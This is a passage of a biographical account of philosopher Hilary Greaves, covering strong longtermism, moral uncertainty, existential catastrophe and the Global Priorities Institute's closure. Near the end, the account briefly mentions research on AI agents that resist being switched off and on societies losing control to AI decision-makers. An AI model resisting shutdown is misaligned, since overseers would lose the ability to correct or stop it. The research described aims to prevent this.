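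With Owen Cotton-Barratt, Greaves returned to moral uncertainty. Under the rule she had studied with Ord, a theory that someone thinks is probably false can determine what they should do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead treated a person's conflicting moral theories like people with different interests who bargain over a joint decision, and found this approach somewhat less prone to that problem. In another paper, Greaves and John Cusbert challenged the common view that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, which Greaves thought philosophers had accepted too quickly. The argument for that view is that if the person had never existed, there would be nobody to be worse off.

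### The case for strong longtermism

The best-known paper from these years is *The case for strong longtermism*, which Greaves wrote with MacAskill. GPI issued it as a working paper in September 2019 and released a revised version in June 2021. It appeared in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves co-edited. The thesis covered "a wide class" of decisions in 2019, but Greaves and MacAskill (2021) confined it to the most important decisions people face today, such as which career to choose and how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause. The argument and figures below come from the 2021 version.

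The first claim, axiological strong longtermism, is about which options are best. According to this claim, any option in those decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins about a hundred years from now. "Best" refers to what one can expect given the evidence at the time.

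To defend this, Greaves and MacAskill needed to estimate how many people the future may hold. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives in each of those 10,000 centuries, there are 10¹⁴ lives to come. If humanity settles the solar system or the galaxy, or if conscious digital minds are possible, the number could be vastly higher, and even a small credence in such a scenario accounts for most of the expected number. A 0.01% credence in a future with 10³⁶ lives adds 10³² to it. They chose 10²⁴ as their main estimate, 10¹⁸ as a low one and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" one that rules out both space settlement and digital minds. In the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Greaves had suggested about 10¹⁵, a billionth of the following year's main estimate.

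A large future matters to a decision only if people can affect it predictably. Greaves and MacAskill accepted that the effects of an action often fade or become impossible to foresee, but they pointed to conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case. If someone can change the probability that the world enters such a condition, the effect does not fade.

Greaves and MacAskill compared spending on pandemic prevention with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They started from a risk of about 1 in 22,000 that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years, and assumed that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut that risk by one hundredth, or about 1 in 2.2 million in absolute terms. Each $100 is one part in 2.5 billion of the total, so it lowers the chance of extinction by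 about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. If there are 10¹⁸ lives to come, $100 saves about 180 lives, at roughly 55 cents each. If there are 10¹⁴, it saves 0.018 lives, at about $5,500 a life, and bednets are better value.

Greaves and MacAskill made similar calculations for finding the remaining large asteroids and for research and policy work on the safety of advanced AI. The table gives their rounded results, in lives saved or the equivalent per $100.

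| Use of the money | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill said that their case holds even on the restricted estimate, but on that estimate only AI safety beats bednets, and its inputs are the least secure, with no hard data behind them. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposed that $1 billion would avert 1% of such cases. A reader who rejects both the very large estimates of the future population and the AI figures therefore has no example left that supports the thesis.

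The calculations add up total welfare, but Greaves and MacAskill argued that their case depends on this less than it seems to. Someone who sees no loss in happy people never being born may not mind extinction much, but can still care whether the enormous number of people who will exist live well or live badly, for example under a permanent dictatorship. They did need to assume that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. If its weight fell by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about 1/23,000 as much as one today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38% agreed with Greaves and MacAskill.

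### From what is best to what one ought to do

The second claim, deontic strong longtermism, is that in the same decisions people ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. Many moral theories deny that people must always do what is best, because they allow people to favour their own interests to some extent and forbid some acts, such as torture, whatever the benefits. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argued from a weaker premise, that one ought to do something close to the best when the stakes are very high, the act would violate no serious prohibition and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. The premise applies to someone who has already decided how much to give to charity, since they lose little by choosing a different charity. Greaves and MacAskill denied that the argument would justify atrocities, partly because some other way of achieving a similar long-term good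 is nearly always available.

Mogensen challenged that premise in a 2019 working paper, *Staking Our Future*. He argued that most actions that affect the distant future also change who will live in it, so the people in a worse future cannot complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Greaves and MacAskill replied that the same is true of climate policy, yet governments plainly ought to act on climate change.

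Other critics hold that tiny benefits to each of a vast number of people do not add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill replied that a single vote or a single soldier in the Second World War also does very little for any particular person, yet people can have a duty to vote or fight. A referee pointed out that nobody in those examples leaves identifiable people to die. A donor who moves money away from present-day charity may be doing something closer to that, and Greaves and MacAskill conceded that the difference could be relevant.

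### Tiny probabilities, cluelessness and scope

Greaves and MacAskill said the axiological case was weakest on three points: the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness, and "fanaticism", the tendency of expected value reasoning to favour minute chances of enormous gains. Suppose one can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

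Part of the reply comes from a paper by Nick Beckstead and Thomas, which describes a series of gambles. Each has a prize ten times larger than the last and a chance of winning that is 1% lower in relative terms. Each gamble looks better than the one before, but after a thousand steps the chance of winning is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps shrinking with further steps. To avoid ending up with the long shot, one must at some step refuse a much larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower, and that leads to other implausible verdicts.

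Greaves and MacAskill also doubted that the relevant probabilities are small enough to be a problem. They noted that cyclists wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they thought that $1 billion spent on AI safety had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This argument works for governments, but a donor who gives $10,000 has, in proportion, a 1 in 10 billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill admitted that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small. Their conclusion was tentative, and it is weakest for private donors, the people most likely to act on the paper.

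Cluelessness was an awkward objection for Greaves, who had argued in 2016 that donors may be unable to tell whether even bednets do good overall. The 2021 paper counts only the near-future benefits of bednets. Greaves and MacAskill replied that work on AI safety has an intended effect, unlike a trivial act with random distant consequences, and that it would be too pessimistic to say such work is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

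Greaves and MacAskill also considered someone who thinks that only 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, that the risk from AI is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would reduce that risk by only 0.001% of its size. On those views, spending on AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They judged this combination of views unreasonable, but accepted that this was contentious. They were less sure of their answer if a rational person may hold a range of credences at once, as Greaves had suggested in 2016. A wide enough range would include some credences on which bednets do better, and then strong longtermism would not be definitely true.

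In 2020 Greaves told Koehler and colleagues that cluelessness should also make people less confident that it is best to help the present generation. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to return to funding bednets. But cluelessness lowers confidence in helping future generations too, so the point gives no positive support to strong longtermism.

David Thorstad, another GPI philosopher, raised a different doubt in *The Scope of Longtermism*. He argued that even if the thesis holds for a few unusual decisions, it may hold for few others. The 2021 wording already allows for much of this, since it covers only the most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill called it possible, "but far from obvious", that far-future effects also matter most in decisions such as whether to have a child. They were also unsure whether the thesis would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its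 income on the best long-term projects. Greaves returned to the question with Christian Tarsney in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023). They acknowledged that the standard case rests on a small set of risks and a small set of choices, and examined whether other projects, such as faster economic growth or better moral values and institutions, could extend it.

Several of the paper's critics were Greaves's colleagues. Tarsney, who also worked at GPI, had examined whether the far future is so hard to predict that short-term effects should decide most choices. The institute's *History of GPI* also lists Thorstad's later papers *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

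### A critic from outside

These colleagues mostly accepted the project of working out how to do the most good, but Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, did not. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), she argued that the movement owes its success mainly to being compatible with the political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it tries to relieve. She called this "moral corruption", while granting that many of the movement's members are sincere. Her main example was animal advocacy, where effective altruists had brought in a lot of money. Organisations that rated well on their measures prospered, while others lost funding or changed their missions to fit. Crary also argued that the movement's talk of the "most good" is confused because it depends on consequentialism, the view that acts are right if they produce the best outcomes.

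Greaves and MacAskill had an answer to the philosophical part. They argued that thinkers who reject the whole idea of an overall good must still explain why high stakes override minor constraints, and they expected any explanation to lead to similar conclusions. This answer doesn't address the charge about institutions, which concerns what happens when a few large funders decide what counts as effective. Crary named Open Philanthropy, GPI's largest early donor, as an example of the movement's financial power. The connection doesn't show that anything was wrong with GPI's research, and GPI published plenty of criticism of its own main thesis. But an argument about how the movement's money shapes a field applies to academic fields as well as to animal charities, and Greaves did not design her work on expected value and collective action to answer it.

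Greaves stepped down as director in 2022. On 20 October of that year, Vox published a profile, *Hilary Greaves is the world’s leading philosopher of the long-term future*, which introduced her to general readers through her questions about what people know and how soon they can know it.

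## Work since 2022, the institute's closure and the present post

Greaves kept her Oxford professorship after stepping down as director and still holds it. The newest dated official record of her work there, the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Philosophy Lecture List for Hilary Term 2026* (2026), correct to 9 February, lists her as teaching a weekly graduate class called "Advanced Topics in Normative Ethics". Her college post is less certain. The faculty's undated page *Merton College* lists her as a supernumerary fellow of Merton, meaning a fellow outside the college's fixed number of posts, but Merton College's *Our people* has no entry for her where her name would come in the alphabet.

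In 2022–23 Greaves was also a visiting professor at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Its director at the time, Gustaf Arrhenius, specializes in population ethics and had co-edited the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, for which Greaves wrote the chapter on optimum population size.

### Does every moral theory need an axiology?

On her home page, which she last updated in May 2023, Greaves said her recent interests were artificial intelligence and how far every plausible moral theory has to include something very close to an axiology, or ranking of outcomes. Much of her earlier work depends on the answer to the second question. Strong longtermism, for example, would have no subject matter if Crary and other critics of effective altruism are right that talk of the overall good is confused.

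A rescue case shows why someone might think an axiology unavoidable. A lifeguard can reach only one of two sinking boats, one with a single passenger and one with five, and has made no promises to anybody. A theory made up only of duties and rights still has to determine what the lifeguard should do. Suppose its verdicts across many such cases are consistent, so that whenever it favours A over B and B over C, it also favours A over C. Those verdicts then amount to a ranking of outcomes, even if the theory's defenders don't call it an axiology.

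The philosopher John Taurek, writing in 1977, would have let the lifeguard choose either boat, because he denied that numbers matter in themselves. That answer is hard to turn into a ranking. If either choice is permissible when the boats hold one and five, it is presumably still permissible when they hold one and six. Yet saving all six is surely better than saving only five of them, so "either is permissible" cannot mean "equally good". An opponent of axiology can take this as proof that some moral theories have none, while a supporter can take it as a reason to find Taurek's theory implausible. The claim Greaves was considering therefore depends heavily on which theories count as plausible. GPI's final list of publications contains no paper by her on the question.

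### Bargaining between moral theories

In 2023, Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt published "A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty" in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. The paper treats the moral theories a person gives some credence to as parties to a negotiation, and applies the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Each party's gain is how much better a deal is for it than what happens if the talks fail, and Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of these gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt account for the person's credences by raising each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it.

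Suppose a donor has £100, a credence of 0.9 in a theory on which only human welfare matters, and a credence of 0.1 in one on which only animal welfare matters. A pound spent on animals does 1,000 times as much good by the second theory as a pound spent on people does by the first. Maximising expected value across the theories sends all the money to animals, since a pound spent on them is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and a pound spent on people is worth only 0.9. If nobody gets anything when talks fail, the bargain gives £90 to people and £10 to animals. The factor of 1,000 makes no difference, because it raises the product by the same proportion for every split. The bargain therefore needs no exchange rate between the theories, whereas the rule that Greaves had studied with Toby Ord did need one.

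But bargaining has drawbacks too. Its result depends on what would happen if the talks failed, and it isn't obvious what that means when the parties are theories in one person's head. It also depends on how many decisions the parties negotiate at once. Suppose two theories have equal credence and there are two yes-or-no choices. Getting its way on the first choice is worth 1 to theory A and 10 to theory B, and on the second choice the values are reversed. If they settle each choice separately, each settlement is a coin toss, and each theory can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. If they settle both together, each concedes the choice that matters less to it and gets 10. By the same reasoning, a person should settle a whole lifetime of choices in one negotiation, which nobody can do. The expected value rule leads to the same choices whether one takes them singly or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt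 tentatively concluded that the expected value rule is better overall, even though it is more prone to let an improbable theory determine the decision.

### Wanting to make a difference

In "On the desire to make a difference" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas distinguished wanting the world to be better from wanting to make it better oneself. Both motives lead to the same act when the outcome is certain, but they can lead to different acts when it is uncertain and the giver dislikes risk.

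Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the east or the west of an island. A rescue boat in the east will save 10 people if the storm hits there. An official could move it west, where it would save 11 if the storm hit there. In either place, the boat saves nobody if the storm hits the other side. Anyone who cares only about the number of survivors should move it, because an even chance of saving 11 people is better than an even chance of saving 10. But an official who cares about the difference she makes sees moving it as an even chance of saving 11 extra people and an even chance of losing 10 who would have been saved. If she minds doing harm twice as much as she likes doing good, she will leave the boat where it is, although moving it gives the islanders a strictly better prospect. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance and regard it as a serious fault, because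 even very risk-averse people can accept a rule against it.

Wanting to be sure of making a difference can also lead a group to do less good. Suppose each of 10,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. A donor who gambles will almost certainly save no one, so donors who want to be sure of having helped all take the certain option, and together they save 10,000 people. If they all gambled, about 100 would succeed, saving around 20,000 people, and the chance of the group saving fewer than 10,000 would be less than one in a million. So when each donor is cautious about her own contribution, the group saves about 10,000 fewer people, and the overall result is no safer.

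Greaves and colleagues concluded that wanting to make a difference can lead a benevolent person astray, not that it is always at odds with benevolence. Someone who gives partly for the satisfaction of personal achievement may accept the arithmetic and carry on. The second example also assumes that the gambles are independent. Donors who all work against the same asteroid succeed or fail together, so having many of them does not spread the risk in the same way.

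### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Researchers who write about the risk of human extinction usually also consider other disasters that would be about as bad and as permanent. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as threats that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord later wrote of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also suggested defining an existential catastrophe as an event that loses a large fraction of expected value. Greaves compared the options in "Concepts of existential catastrophe", a 2024 survey in *The Monist*. She asked whether to define the term by actual outcomes or by prospects at the time, whether prospects should mean expected value or potential, and which probabilities to use to calculate expected value.

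The definitions can disagree about a single event. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world, and the chance of the good future drops to 1%. Under a definition based on expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because expected value has fallen by 98%, from 50 to 1. If potential means the best future people can still reach, humanity has lost none of it, because a future worth 100 is still possible. And if rebels overthrow the regime and the good future follows, a definition based on actual results implies that there was no catastrophe.

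The choice of probabilities also raises a stranger problem about when a catastrophe happens. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that has been on course for Earth for centuries and that nobody can deflect. If the probabilities are people's credences, expected value falls sharply on the day of the discovery, so the discovery would seem to be the catastrophe. If they are objective chances, the catastrophe may have happened centuries ago, when the asteroid's path became fixed. Most people would instead say that it happens when the asteroid hits.

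Two experts who put the risk this century at 1% and 10% may be estimating different things if they define it differently. The definition also affects the case for strong longtermism, part of which concerns permanent dictatorship rather than extinction. A definition based only on lost possibilities could leave out a dictatorship that someone might just conceivably overthrow.

### Adapting society to AI

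The only one of Greaves's papers on GPI's list that is specifically about AI is "Societal adaptation to advanced AI" (2024), written with Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung. Many proposals for reducing AI risks involve controlling which systems developers build and who gets access to them. Bernardi and colleagues gave two reasons why this may not be enough. As it gets cheaper to reproduce a given capability, more developers can do it, and a restriction that now applies to a few companies would have to cover many more. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a system that finds flaws in software is useful both for repairing the software and for attacking it.

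They therefore recommended working on adaptation as well, meaning reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. An adaptive measure can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. In one of their examples, election manipulation, a law against using AI to fake recordings of a candidate may deter people from trying, which is avoidance. A reliable way to check where a recording came from is a defence, since the manipulator still acts but deceives fewer voters. Rerunning a vote that the fakes have corrupted is a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues described adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society identifies risks, works out responses and puts them into practice, and they made recommendations to governments and companies for improving it.

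Their other examples are cyberterrorism and the loss of control to AI systems that make decisions. Adaptation looks weakest against the second. A society can restore its computers from backups after an attack, but if it has lost control of its important decisions, it may no longer be able to apply a remedy. Almost everything then depends on avoidance and defence, or on limiting what developers build. Bernardi and colleagues offered adaptation as a complement to such limits, so this is not an objection to their proposal, but it does mean that adaptation helps least against the permanent disasters that matter most in Greaves's other work.

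All five authors made the recommendations jointly. Greaves had also written about AI risk with MacAskill, in their cost-effectiveness estimates for strong longtermism, but neither her home page nor GPI's list includes a paper on AI by her alone.

### Essays on Longtermism

Greaves edited *Essays on Longtermism: Present Action for the Distant Future* (Oxford University Press, 2025) with Jacob Barrett, a political philosopher at GPI, and David Thorstad, one of the most persistent critics of longtermism among her colleagues. The volume contains the final version of her paper with MacAskill and several chapters that challenge it.

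Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley asked how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. They thought longtermism demands too much to guide a democracy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argued that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on prevention than governments do, and that this spending would achieve most of what longtermists want. Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson considered the possibility that the future is infinite. If the total value is infinite whatever anyone does, people can no longer work out which act is better by adding up value. They thought one could often avoid this problem by considering only the finite part of the world that an act predictably affects, though not if the act might have infinite effects.

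A chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and the economist Maya Eden bears most directly on the figures in Greaves and MacAskill's argument. Greaves and MacAskill counted only the near-future benefit of bednets. In standard population models, though, the size of each generation depends on the size of the last. In a stable population, a child who survives because of a bednet adds about one person to each later generation, for as long as humanity lasts.

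On the 2021 figures, $100 spent on bednets therefore adds about 0.025 people to every future generation. The same $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With ten billion people in each generation, that adds 0.01 people per generation in expectation, and pandemic prevention adds about 0.000002. A longer future multiplies all three numbers equally, so its length no longer favours preventing extinction. Strong longtermism could still hold, since nearly all the value of a bednet would then lie in the far future, but its best-known practical conclusion would no longer follow.

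The result depends on the extra people having a lasting effect on population size. If food or land limits the population, or if parents have fewer children when more children survive, the effect of saving one life will fade within a few generations. The comparison becomes more complicated still if humanity expands into space. Even so, the chapter shows that the original comparison depended heavily on leaving out the later effects of bednets.

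### The end of GPI

Eva Vivalt, an economist who took leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves as director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited Greaves with creating a community of philosophers and economists around the subject and planned to strengthen the economics side. Vivalt had earlier collected studies of bednets, deworming drugs and cash transfers to find out which worked best, but the results varied greatly from one study to the next. She reasoned that if effects are this hard to predict in a well-studied field, they must be even harder to predict elsewhere. Her plans included more research on decisions under uncertainty, more empirical work, a move into psychology and possibly some work on AI.

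A little under two years after arriving, Vivalt announced that she was resigning for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who worked on risks from AI, would be acting director. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing statement.

Funding problems may have contributed to the closure. When Vivalt resigned, she acknowledged that funding had become harder to get. But she said GPI had decided to run its summer fellowship less often mainly because it took so much of researchers' time, not because of a funding shortage. Her remarks do not establish why the institute closed a year or more later. People sometimes confuse GPI with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, which closed in April 2024. That institute blamed years of administrative difficulty with the Faculty of Philosophy, including a freeze on hiring and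 fundraising. GPI belonged to the same faculty but has made no such complaint.

Over seven years GPI held 20 academic workshops, and its predoctoral programme in economics placed 14 people at universities including Stanford, Chicago, MIT and Zurich. Its publication list has five books, two of them edited by Greaves, and well over a hundred papers. In one of these papers, "What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?" (2021), Greaves and 28 others, including philosophers and economists, agreed that a theory should not be ruled out merely because it implies that conclusion, though they disagreed about much else in population ethics.

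By the end, the list also had sections on psychology, animal welfare, consciousness and AI, which shows how far GPI's interests had spread beyond longtermism. Thornley, for instance, applied decision theory to designing AI agents that are good at their tasks but do not resist being switched off. He proposed training them to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they have no reason to give anything up to influence the timing.

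In October 2026 the London School of Economics announced a Global Priorities Research Group, which LSE says is meant to help individuals and institutions decide how to allocate their resources. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, is funding the group with a gift of $5.3 million (Weinberg 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*). So if lack of funds contributed to GPI's closure, it was not because Good Ventures had lost interest in the subject. The group will concentrate on philosophical questions about the effects of transformative AI, and also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings against each other.

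Greaves's co-authors Mogensen and Thomas lead the group. Early in 2026 they were still teaching a graduate class on decision theory together at Oxford, in the same term as Greaves's class on ethics. Mogensen has since moved to LSE, and Thomas has posts at both universities. Weinberg did not mention Greaves in connection with the group.
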